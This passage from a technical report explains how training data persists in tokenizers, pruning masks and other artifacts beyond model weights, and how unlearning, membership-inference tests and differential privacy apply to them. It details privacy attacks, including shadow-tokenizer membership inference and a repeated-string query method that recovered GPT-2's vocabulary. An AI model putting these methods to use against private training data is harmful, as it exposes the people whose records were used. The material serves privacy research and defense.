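# How training data persists in tokenizers, pruning masks, hyperparameters, data filters, teacher outputs and reward models

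## What can carry training data besides a model's weights?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training sets its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and these hold most of what the model takes from its data. Developers sometimes have to remove data because a person asks for erasure, a copyright owner objects, or the material turns out to be dangerous or just bad. They then usually delete the files and retrain the model or edit its weights.

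Developers also compute other things from a model's training data and often keep them for years. In this report, an *artifact* is anything that a developer computes from data and reuses to build or run a model, other than that model's own weights. An artifact can outlast both the files it came from and the first model it was used for.

### From raw text to a deployed model

Developers start with raw text, much of it from the web. *Data filters*, rules or small classifiers often built from examples of good and bad text, select which documents to keep. An algorithm then builds the *tokenizer* from a sample of text. The tokenizer is a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments that turns any input into a sequence of numbered pieces. Developers use trial runs to choose the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that training itself does not adjust, and keep the values that score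 best on held-back data. A long training run then produces the weights. To make the model cheaper to run, the developer may remove the weights that matter least, and a *pruning mask* records which ones stay. The finished model may serve as a *teacher*, whose answers or probabilities become training data for a smaller student model. Finally, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers use those preferences to train a *reward model*, whose scores guide further training.

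Developers often reuse these artifacts. Many later models from other developers use GPT-2's tokenizer. Google built VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model meant to protect the privacy of its training text, using the tokenizer from earlier Gemma and Gemini models and the filtering techniques from Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Artifacts also affect one another. A filter changes the text used to build the tokenizer, the tokenizer affects every trial run, and a teacher's answers can train the next filter.

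### Reveal, depend, reintroduce

Let D be all the data, F the part to remove, and R the rest. An artifact can relate to F in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The artifact *depends* on F if it would come out differently without F or, when chance plays a role in building it, if the probabilities of the possible outcomes would differ. It *reveals* F if someone can tell from examining it that the developer used F. It *reintroduces* F if using it causes a new model to regain what the removal took away.

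An artifact can reveal that F was used only if it depends on F, because an artifact that would have been identical without F cannot show whether F was used. Artifacts often depend on F without revealing it. For example, a learning rate of 0.001 might have been 0.003 without F, but no outsider could tell. Reintroducing F is a separate matter, and a single vocabulary entry is enough to illustrate the difference.

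*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traced several odd entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), to the usernames of the most active members of r/counting. Members of this Reddit forum count upward together, posting ever-larger whole numbers for years. One member made 163,477 posts, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The tokenizer's algorithm gives a string its own entry only if the string recurs often in the source text, so these entries are close to proof that the source text included material from or about the forum.

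The developers of two later models, GPT-J and Phi-2, reused this tokenizer but trained on other text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested many models with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary vocabulary entry a very likely next output. GPT-J and Phi-2 both assigned " SolidGoldMagikarp" a probability below 1%, while the entry was not among GPT-2's failures. Land and Bartolo think this is probably because the later models' training text differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. The later models had the username in their vocabulary but could hardly repeat it, let alone recite a counting thread. The tokenizer is therefore evidence of the forum's text but does not pass that text on. By contrast, a teacher model that had trained on the forum could pass on the counting threads themselves by writing them out for a student model to learn from.

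### Machine unlearning and its reference point

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without the removed data. It exists because nobody can open a model and cut out one document. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain, the parameters offer no clean way to find a single training example, so "removing" it strictly means training a new model on the other examples. That is the field's usual standard, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) puts it as an equation. With A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method, and with the letters used above:

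U(A(D), D, F) = A(R)

Applying the shortcut to the old model should produce the same model as retraining on the remaining data. If training involves randomness, the two resulting models should have the same distribution.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls a method exact if it meets the equation, certified if it provably comes close in a statistical sense, and heuristic if it carries no guarantee. Most methods for deep networks are heuristic. The paper also proves that no test of a model's outputs alone can show that the data are gone from the network. Its case study used an image classifier with a backdoor, a planted trigger that forces a wrong answer. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but one to ten further training steps brought the backdoor back because earlier layers still held it.

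Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the common label for retraining, in quotation marks because retraining removes listed documents but not general patterns. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still be able to draw something very like him.

The equation also hides an assumption: it treats training as a function of the documents alone. In practice training takes artifacts as inputs too. Write g for the procedure that builds an artifact, so that the original one is g(D). There are now two things that "retraining on the remaining data" could mean:

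A(R; g(D)), new weights with the old artifact

A(R; g(R)), new weights with an artifact rebuilt from the remaining data

An unlearning method can match the first line perfectly, and so count as exact, while F still affects the model through g(D). The harm varies greatly. An old tokenizer may retain a username. An old filter may still let F influence which documents the new model trains on. An old teacher could pass on the substance of F, rewritten as answers, to a student whose own files contain none of the original documents. The second line is therefore the proper reference, and can be called *rebuild without the data*. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) similarly aims to eliminate the effects of improperly used data on any component of a model.

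Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach the second line in a small system. Their image classifier uses features designed by hand before any data arrive, and a final layer computed with an exact formula. They choose one of eight candidate settings by its score on validation data. The classifier then labels 44,000 unlabelled images over three rounds and refits on those labels, so it is in effect its own teacher. To delete an image, the method subtracts that image's contribution from stored sums and rechecks every choice the deletion could have changed. The result matched a full rerun, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests.

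Hundreds of the self-assigned labels flipped each round. A shortcut that kept the old labels would have continued training the classifier on answers that the deleted images had helped to produce. But exactness reduced accuracy, which was 49% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A ready-made feature extractor raised it to 98%, but the guarantee then no longer covered the data used to train the extractor.

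### Testing with shadow copies

An outsider cannot rerun a developer's process with and without F, but can sometimes imitate it. *Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given example or dataset went into a model or artifact. Its main form uses *shadow* copies that the tester builds. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presents the reference method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). For one example and a model that sorts inputs into classes, LiRA works as follows.

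1. Draw a random dataset that resembles the developer's. Train one copy on it with the example included and one with the example left out. Repeat until there are many of each; Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 copies in total.
2. For every copy, take the probability p that it assigns to the example's correct label and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values fall roughly into a bell curve.
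3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the copies with the example and another to the scores of the copies without it.
4. Compute φ for the real model. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.
5. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, declare that the example was in the training data.

The curves are for this one example. This matters because some examples are easy for any model, so a low error on an easy photograph is weak evidence that it was in the training set.

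Membership inference on an artifact follows the same procedure as on a model's weights, except that the score is different. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) built shadow tokenizers with and without a dataset and compared their vocabularies with the real tokenizer's. Tokenizers suit this method because they take little compute to build from scratch, whereas each shadow copy of a large language model would need its own pretraining run.

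Three numbers describe how well such a test works. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real members that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

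An AUC can be very misleading. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.5005, almost the same as guessing, yet it completely exposes the people it identifies. Conversely, an actual test that uses only the model's error was right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA found 8.4% of members at that rate.

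Even with a low false-positive rate, many flagged examples can be wrong when members are rare. With LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 99% of flagged candidates are members if half of all candidates are. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, that share falls to about 46%, because the many non-members produce more false alarms. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that LiRA was weaker still against models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, and that at very strict thresholds the set of flagged examples changed considerably from one run to the next. LiRA remains the main benchmark for newer tests, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

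A convincing positive result shows that the artifact reveals the data, but a negative result doesn't rule out that the artifact depends on the data in a way this score misses. The result also depends on what the observer has access to. In a separate experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a LiRA-style test did no better than chance when given only the model after exact deletion. When given both the old and new models, the same test identified a deleted batch of 250 records with an AUC of 0.953, even though the new model did not depend on those records.

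### Differential privacy

Shadow copies can find a leak but cannot rule one out. *Differential privacy* works from the other end, with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of a computation's output. Let M be a computation that uses some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

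Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the two datasets give nearly the same probability of any result, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether the record was included. With ε = 2, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 7.4. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

Later processing cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee, a property that *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists as post-processing immunity. Let f be any later step that does not use the private data again, such as rounding the weights or generating text from them. The final result f(M(D)) falls in a set T exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that f maps into T. The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for this one, with the same ε and δ. If f involves chance, it amounts to a random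 choice among fixed functions, and the inequality still holds after averaging over them.

The guarantee of differentially private training does not cover earlier data processing. If a filter deletes every document that has a near-duplicate, adding one record can remove many others, so two datasets that differed in one record can differ in many by the time training starts. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that deduplication before private training can void the guarantee.

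VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers its weights but not its tokenizer. Sinha and colleagues trained the weights with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When they gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, they detected no case in which it continued with the original text. They describe the tokenizer as "non-private", so the guarantee does not limit what its 256,000 entries reveal about training data. The recitation test did not measure this either.

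The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Leaving δ aside, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records together. Some documents entered VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document that appears seven times, this simple bound is ε = 14, which allows the document's presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a million. The same formula gives practically no protection to a forum with thousands of posts as a whole.

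### Capacity in bits

An artifact's size limits how much information it can carry about the training data, and this limit can be calculated without an experiment. An artifact that can take n different values can distinguish at most n different histories of the data, so its *capacity* is log₂ n bits. For example, a choice among eight candidate settings carries at most 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. The sizes in this table are illustrative.

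| Artifact | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One setting chosen from 8 candidates | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
| Filter decisions on a million documents | 1 bit for each keep-or-drop decision | 1 million bits |
| Tokenizer with 50,257 entries of about 6 bytes | 50,257 × 48 bits | 2.4 million bits |
| A million tokens of teacher text from that vocabulary | 1,000,000 × log₂ 50,257 | 15.6 million bits |
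| Pruning mask over a billion weights | 1 bit for each weight | 1 billion bits |
| Reward model with a billion 16-bit weights | 1 billion × 16 bits | 16 billion bits |

These limits show what an artifact cannot carry. Three bits cannot hold a paragraph, so no model will recover a deleted paragraph from that one setting alone. But the limits normally overestimate how much an artifact carries about F, because most of its capacity goes to unrelated matters, such as common English words in a tokenizer.

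A large capacity doesn't show that an artifact leaks training data. A pruning mask for a model with a billion weights can hold a billion bits, but if a developer sets each bit by tossing a coin, the mask contains nothing about anyone's data. An artifact with a small capacity can still be harmful, since a single bit is enough to record whether a particular person's file was in the training set.

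## What does a tokenizer retain of the text it was built from?

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a list of strings that occurred often in the text it was built from. Most of the list would be the same for any large sample of the web, but a small part depends on the particular sample and can show which website, or even which document, a developer used.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. The algorithm splits the text into words, so that no vocabulary entry can run from one word into the next, and breaks each word into single bytes (roughly, characters). Then it does the following:

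1. Count every pair of neighboring pieces in the text.
2. Merge the most frequent pair into a new piece and add that piece to the vocabulary.
3. Replace the pair with the new piece everywhere in the text.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Each resulting piece is a *token*.

Take a corpus that consists of "the" nine times, "this" five times and "is" three times, with room for four merges.

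| Step | Pair counts | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t+h 14, h+e 9, i+s 8, h+i 5 | th |
| 2 | th+e 9, i+s 8, th+i 5 | the |
| 3 | i+s 8, th+i 5 | is |
| 4 | th+is 5 | this |

If the text also includes a small forum where a member called "zq" signs six posts, the first three merges stay the same, because their counts of 14, 9 and 8 all exceed six. At the fourth step, z+q occurs six times and th+is only five, so "zq" takes the last place and "this" drops out. Anyone who finds "zq" in the vocabulary and knows that hardly anybody outside the forum writes it has good evidence that the developer used the forum. If the member had signed only four posts, the merges would have been the same as without the forum, so no test of them could have detected it.

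### Detecting a website from its vocabulary entries

Tong and colleagues tested this on real web text. They took 1,681,296 pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and treated each website as one dataset. They built target tokenizers with 80,000 to 200,000 entries from a random half of the sites, then tried to work out which sites were in that half. They compared five scores:

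- *Merge similarity* compares the target's merge order with that of shadow tokenizers built with and without the site.
- *Vocabulary overlap* ignores all entries that appear in both groups of shadow tokenizers and measures how well the remaining ones match the target's.
- *Frequency estimation* looks for an entry that is rare overall and occurs mostly on the site in question. It needs only one shadow tokenizer.
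- *Naive Bayes* takes the entries that the algorithm merged last and combines the chances that each came from the site.
- *Compression rate* checks whether the tokenizer packs the site's text into unusually few tokens.

Only the two scores based on distinctive entries worked well. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 vocabulary entries, vocabulary overlap had an AUC of 0.771 and identified 34.6% of the member sites at a false-positive rate of 1%. Frequency estimation had an AUC of 0.740 and identified 27.9%. The AUC for naive Bayes never exceeded 0.572, and those for merge similarity and compression rate stayed within 0.01 of chance (0.5).

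Larger vocabularies leaked more, as one would expect from BPE, since each further merge accepts a less frequent pair. At 80,000 entries, the AUC of vocabulary overlap was only 0.693. Larger sites were also easier to detect. For those with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was 0.882 and the true-positive rate was 62.5%.

These figures are more reliable than many published for language models, where testers often have to guess which texts were in the training data. Tong and colleagues chose the members at random and checked that a classifier given only the sites' words could not separate members from non-members (AUC 0.513). Building one shadow tokenizer took about a minute and a half, and 96 took just over two hours.

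The test also worked when the shadow tokenizers were built from different text than the target. With a target built from the Pile, another large text collection, and shadows built from C4, vocabulary overlap still had an AUC of 0.757, although its true-positive rate fell to 21%. In another experiment, the researchers inserted an invented five-letter string 40 times into a single document, and both of the stronger scores identified such documents perfectly. This case was easy by design, but it shows that one document can be enough to leave a detectable trace in a tokenizer.

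Tong and colleagues could not run the test on commercial tokenizers because the companies don't publish the text used to build them, so the results couldn't be checked. Instead, they compared the first 120,000 entries of several commercial vocabularies. Even the most similar pair, from DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3, shared only 38.5% of their combined entries. Different mixes of languages would also produce such differences, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could identify a particular website from a vocabulary. A positive test result would also apply only to the text used to build the tokenizer. ChatGLM, for example, uses an OpenAI tokenizer, so testing that tokenizer wouldn't show what ChatGLM was trained on.

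### Why rare entries carry the evidence

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain this pattern with a simple model. A string gets an entry if its count in the text reaches some threshold θ, which depends on the size of the vocabulary. Let F be the dataset in question and R the rest of the text, and let n(t) be the count of string t in each. Then t has an entry

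- without F, if n_R(t) ≥ θ
- with F, if n_R(t) + n_F(t) ≥ θ

A tester doesn't know n_R(t), so each string has only some probability of an entry in either case. Write e_i = 1 if string i has an entry and e_i = 0 if it does not. The evidence from all the strings that F uses then adds up to

Λ = Σ log [ P(e_i | F included) / P(e_i | F not included) ]

If the strings are independent of one another, no other test based on the same entries finds more members at the same false-positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

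The best evidence comes from strings that are frequent on the forum and rare elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a common word has a 98% chance of an entry without the forum and 99% with it. Finding that entry adds log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01, to the total. If the forum raises a username's chance from 2% to 60%, finding the username adds log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, over 300 times as much.

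Jain and colleagues built a practical test on this idea. It splits a site's text with the target tokenizer and measures the share of tokens that few shadow tokenizers have in their vocabularies. It then subtracts the average share under shadow tokenizers built without the site. The final score combines several such measures. The test needs 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers, while the vocabulary overlap test used 96. The two tests compare as follows on the same C4 websites.

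| Vocabulary size | AUC, vocabulary overlap | AUC, rare-entry test | Members found at 1% false positives, vocabulary overlap | Members found at 1% false positives, rare-entry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The new test ranks sites better at every vocabulary size, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it is better only for the larger vocabularies. Jain and colleagues attribute this to small vocabularies having too few nearly unique entries. For anyone who wants to accuse a company of using a particular site, the last two columns matter more than the AUC, and the improvement in those columns is small at best.

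In the threshold model, merge order gives the tester no further information once they know which entries exist and how often F uses them. The bulk of the text determines the order, and a single site matters only when it pushes a string over the threshold. In the toy corpus, the forum did not change the first three merges. The failure of merge similarity in the earlier experiments is consistent with this. Jain and colleagues also searched for other kinds of evidence and found only one that was distinct, a measure of which entries occur together. It had an AUC of 0.574 by itself and raised the combined score by 0.008.

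The model simplifies real BPE, which counts pairs of pieces. Earlier merges change what those pieces are, so a string's final count doesn't settle whether it gets an entry. The vocabulary also has a fixed number of places, so entries are not independent. For example, "zq" got an entry only by displacing "this". The test is therefore a good one for actual tokenizers, but it is the best possible test only for the model. Jain and colleagues tested it only on BPE tokenizers and C4 websites.

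### What merge order does reveal

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a tokenizer's merge order to estimate the proportions of different languages and kinds of text in its training data.

Their method relies on the fact that each merge was the most frequent pair at that moment. Let α_i be the unknown share of category i, and let c_i(p) be how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after all earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m at some step, then for every other pair p,

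Σ α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(p)

Suppose a tokenizer was built from text that is a share α English and a share 1 − α computer code. At one step the algorithm merges t+h, which occurs 20 times per page of English and 4 times per page of code, rather than a pair of spaces, which occurs 2 and 12 times. Since the algorithm merges the most frequent pair, 20α + 4(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 12(1 − α), so English makes up at least about 31% of the text. At another step it merges a semicolon and a line break, which occur together 0 times per page of English and 10 times per page of code, rather than a pair that occurs 5 and 1 times, so English makes up at most about 64%.

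Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The samples never match the original text exactly, so some of the inequalities will conflict. The method picks the shares that violate them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The typical error was around 0.02 percentage points per language for mixtures of five languages, and a little over one point for mixtures of five kinds of source, such as books, code and Wikipedia. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's and 39% non-English for GPT-4o's.

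This doesn't conflict with the threshold model, because the two results concern different amounts of text. In the website experiments, an average site supplied about 0.05% of the pages, far too little to reorder many common pairs. A natural or programming language can make up a large part of the text, and then it affects thousands of merges. Jain and colleagues accept that their claim about order may fail for a dataset that large. So if a developer had to remove all source code from its training data, the merge order of a tokenizer built before the removal would still show that the code had been there, whereas evidence of a single removed website would be in the rare entries.

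### Defenses

The obvious defense is to delete rare entries. Tong and colleagues removed every entry that occurred fewer than 64 times in the tokenizer's training text. For a vocabulary that started with 200,000 entries, this lowered the AUC of vocabulary overlap from 0.771 to 0.717. Efficiency fell only slightly, from an average of 5.025 bytes of English Wikipedia text per token to 5.000. But the AUC for the largest sites was still 0.797.

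Jain and colleagues then tested the defense against a tester who knows about it and adjusts to it. Deleting the entries most distinctive of member sites cut the AUC of their original test from 0.822 to 0.548, but an adjusted test reached 0.694. Without its own entries, a member site's text breaks into more pieces, and this fragmentation is also evidence of membership.

The other defenses did no better at realistic vocabulary sizes. Randomizing the merge order left the AUC at about 0.71, as expected if order was never the main evidence. Capping each site's contribution worked with 12,000 entries (AUC 0.523) but not with 200,000 (0.725), probably because a large vocabulary includes strings with very low counts. Deleting entries that occurred fewer than 256 times gave the strongest protection, lowering the AUC to about 0.59, but it removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 entries.

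These results are harder to interpret because, with 80,000 entries, the rare-entry test did better on a tokenizer with mild pruning (0.823) than on one with none (0.750). Jain and colleagues refitted the test's weights for the defended tokenizers, which may be the reason, but they don't explain the difference. Neither team tested a tokenizer with a differential privacy guarantee.

Keeping a tokenizer's vocabulary secret does not reliably protect it. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary just by sending the model text. Their test relies on the limited number of tokens, N, that a model can take in at once. They told the model that their favorite color was red, repeated a candidate string 3N/4 times, and asked for the color. If the string is a single token, everything fits and the model can still answer "red", but if it takes two tokens, the repetitions push the first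 sentence out of range and the model no longer sees the color.

Working up from single bytes to longer strings took 819,869,857 queries and revealed the Reddit usernames, among other things. Looking up particular text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte. Debenedetti and colleagues see little harm in GPT-2's case because its text was public, but they warn about tokenizers built from private text such as medical records.

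### Glitch tokens

Those usernames are the best-known *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that cause strange behavior because they almost never appeared in the model's own training text. Willison noted in 2023 that when GPT-4 was asked to repeat " davidjl", it produced strings such as "jndl" and "JDL".

*SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* attributes the r/counting usernames to the "Hall of Counters", a chart of the forum's top posters, and identifies " davidjl" as a shortened form of the username davidjl123. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* later traced almost every entry on that post's list, partly by searching OpenWebText, which can show only a likely source because it is a recreation of GPT-2's training data. It is also impossible to tell from the entry alone whether a username recurred in a chart or in forum posts.

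The strange behavior comes from how models represent tokens. A model has a row of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each vocabulary entry, which it uses in place of the string. It learns what an entry means only from training text in which that entry occurs. If the entry never occurs, its input row stays near its starting value or shrinks toward zero, and the token has no learned meaning.

GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and only 10 of the 993 most suspicious entries failed Land and Bartolo's repetition test. OLMo v1.7 reused essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 of 993 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but the most likely cause is a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's, as in GPT-J and Phi-2.

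Land and Bartolo traced several odd entries in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to single documents. They could do this because StarCoder2's developers had published the text the tokenizer was built from. One document was a Java file that demonstrated very long variable names with run-together Latin filler text, and another was a list of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German dialect names. So a single document can add entries to a real tokenizer, not only to one in an experiment designed to produce that result.

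### Does an old tokenizer bring removed text back?

If a developer deletes a forum's text from the training data but keeps the tokenizer built with it, the old vocabulary still reveals that the forum was included. The vocabulary also affects a new model trained on the remaining text, because it determines how every sentence is split into tokens.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more probability a model assigns to a string's characters when the string has its own vocabulary entry. BPE ranks its candidate entries, and the vocabulary size cuts the ranking off at an arbitrary point. Strings just above the cutoff are therefore much like strings just below it, except that they have an entry. Comparing the two groups gave an estimated increase of up to 17 times in small models and about 2.7 times in models with 850 million parameters.

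This effect applies to strings that appear in the model's training data. If "zq" is still in the remaining text, its old tokenizer entry could make the new model more likely to write it, but if it isn't, the new model will probably have trouble writing it at all, as GPT-J and Phi-2 did with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

The direct test would train two models on the remaining text, one with the old tokenizer and one with a rebuilt one, and compare how much of the deleted text each can reproduce. None of these studies did that, but nothing in their results suggests that a tokenizer can restore passages or knowledge. That seems unlikely, since each entry contains only a short string and no surrounding text.

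The exception is a short string that someone wants removed. A username, an unusual surname or part of a password can appear word for word in the vocabulary file, where anyone with the file can read it. StarCoder2's vocabulary contains "BjKPZFq", a fragment from a document full of encoded strings. In such cases the tokenizer has kept the removed data itself, even if no model can use it.

### The cost of replacing a tokenizer

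Rebuilding a tokenizer takes little compute, but making an existing model work with the new one takes much more. Each embedding belongs to a particular vocabulary entry, so a new vocabulary needs new embeddings. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has separate input and output tables, each with 128,256 entries of 4,096 numbers. Together they hold about 1.05 billion numbers, or 13% of the model. The other weights were trained on text split the old way, so they would need further training too. A developer can speed this up by calculating the new embeddings from the old ones, but the old ones may also depend on the removed data.

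The extra work of replacing the tokenizer therefore depends on how the developer removes the data. If the developer retrains from scratch, it has to train new embeddings anyway, so rebuilding the tokenizer first adds very little. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, but a new tokenizer would bring much of that work back.

Deleting single entries can damage others. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted the merges behind all the glitch tokens in two models. Their definition of a glitch token is much broader and counts any entry that a model cannot correctly repeat, spell or measure in characters. The deletions fixed 37% to 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6% to 10% of the normal ones, because longer entries are built from shorter ones. Without "rastructure", for instance, one tokenizer could no longer form "Infrastructure".

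A username that isn't part of a longer entry should be safe to delete from a tokenizer's vocabulary, but fragments of it can remain. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has entries for both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome".

Tang and colleagues' solution leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token with a sequence of normal ones before the text reaches the model. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average across ten models and broke no normal ones. It doesn't protect privacy, because the username is still in the vocabulary file.

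## Do pruning masks preserve the influence of deleted examples?

*Pruning* sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, which makes the model smaller or faster. The *mask* marks each weight the developer keeps with a 1 and each one removed with a 0. The share of zeros is the model's *sparsity*. The training data affect the mask by shaping the weights that determine it, although the mask, unlike a tokenizer's vocabulary, contains no readable text.

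### How pruning produces a mask

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. This example uses it to remove three of five invented weights (60% sparsity), once after training on all the data and once after training without F, the data to be deleted.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.31 | −0.47 | 0.12 |
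| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained without F | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.44 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No weight moved by more than 0.13, but weights 3 and 4 were close enough in size to trade places.

*One-shot* pruning removes weights once, at the end of training. *Iterative* pruning removes some weights, resets the remaining weights to their random starting values, trains again, and repeats until it reaches the target sparsity. *Structured* pruning removes whole units of the network, such as channels, instead of single weights.

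Ordinary unlearning methods change a pruned model's weights but leave its mask alone. Each update has the form

new weight = mask value × (old weight − step)

A pruned weight has a mask value of 0, so it stays at zero whatever the step. Such a method can at best produce A(R; g(D)), which has new weights but the old mask.

### A mask can hold a working classifier

If a developer keeps a share k of p weights, the number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose kp items from p. *No Free Prune* (2024) uses the logarithm of this number as the upper limit on a mask's information. For large p it is approximately

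p × [−k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)] bits

At 60% sparsity, a pruning mask can hold at most 0.97 bits of information per weight, or about 1.3 megabytes for ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights. At 95% sparsity, the limit falls to 0.29 bits per weight, because there are fewer ways to choose which 5% of the weights to keep.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that masks can use some of this capacity. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, made a magnitude mask from the trained weights, and applied that mask to the network's random starting weights. The masked network got nearly 40% of digits right, against 10% for guessing. Its remaining weights had never been trained, so the improvement over guessing must have come from the mask.

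They called such masks *supermasks* and then trained some directly, adjusting which weights to keep while the weights themselves stayed random. With a correction for the number of weights removed, the best of these reached 97.8% accuracy on the digits and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training of the weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues did the same on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They gave every random weight a score, used the top 30% in each layer, and trained only the scores. The result matched the 73.3% accuracy of a conventionally trained network of about the same size.

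Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask and one random seed are enough to rebuild such a network, so a developer who deleted the weights but kept the mask and seed could still recover all of it.

That case is extreme because training produced only the mask. An ordinary magnitude mask carries less information, and that information may be general. A network can learn what a 7 looks like without depending on any particular picture of a 7, so 40% accuracy on digits doesn't show that the mask preserves details of any one person's handwriting.

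How much influence a mask passes on also depends on the starting weights. Pruned networks train poorly from new random weights. Zhou and colleagues attributed this mainly to the changed signs, because the networks trained well again when each kept weight started with its original sign. Retraining from new random weights therefore probably destroys much of the influence an old mask could pass on, while reusing the original seed would preserve it.

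### Does deleting data change the mask?

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that people who withdraw their data have a right to have its influence removed from the pruning mask too. Their main evidence is a comparison of two ResNet-18 models pruned iteratively to 60% sparsity, one trained on all the data and the other with 5% of it deleted. The pruned positions overlapped by only about 58%, and the researchers conclude that pruning depends on the data.

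The 58% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two unrelated masks would overlap. A mask that prunes 60% of all positions at random will also prune about 60% of the positions that another mask prunes. So 58% could mean that the two masks overlap no more than unrelated masks would, or that they are almost identical, depending on what it is a percentage of.

| 58% as a share of | Two unrelated masks | What 58% would mean |
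|---|---|---|
| Positions that one mask prunes | 60% | No more alike than chance |
| Positions that at least one mask prunes | 0.36 / 0.84 = 43% | Clearly more alike than chance |
| All positions in the network | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Almost identical, since the maximum is 60% |

Xiao and colleagues don't state which they used. Their formula for overlap divides the number of weights that both masks keep by the total number of positions, so at 60% sparsity it could never exceed 40%. Elsewhere they call the measure "Intersection over Mask" and report values too high for that formula, such as 85% for a model that keeps 81% of its weights. The first row of the table is therefore the most likely reading, which would mean the masks overlap very slightly less than they would by chance.

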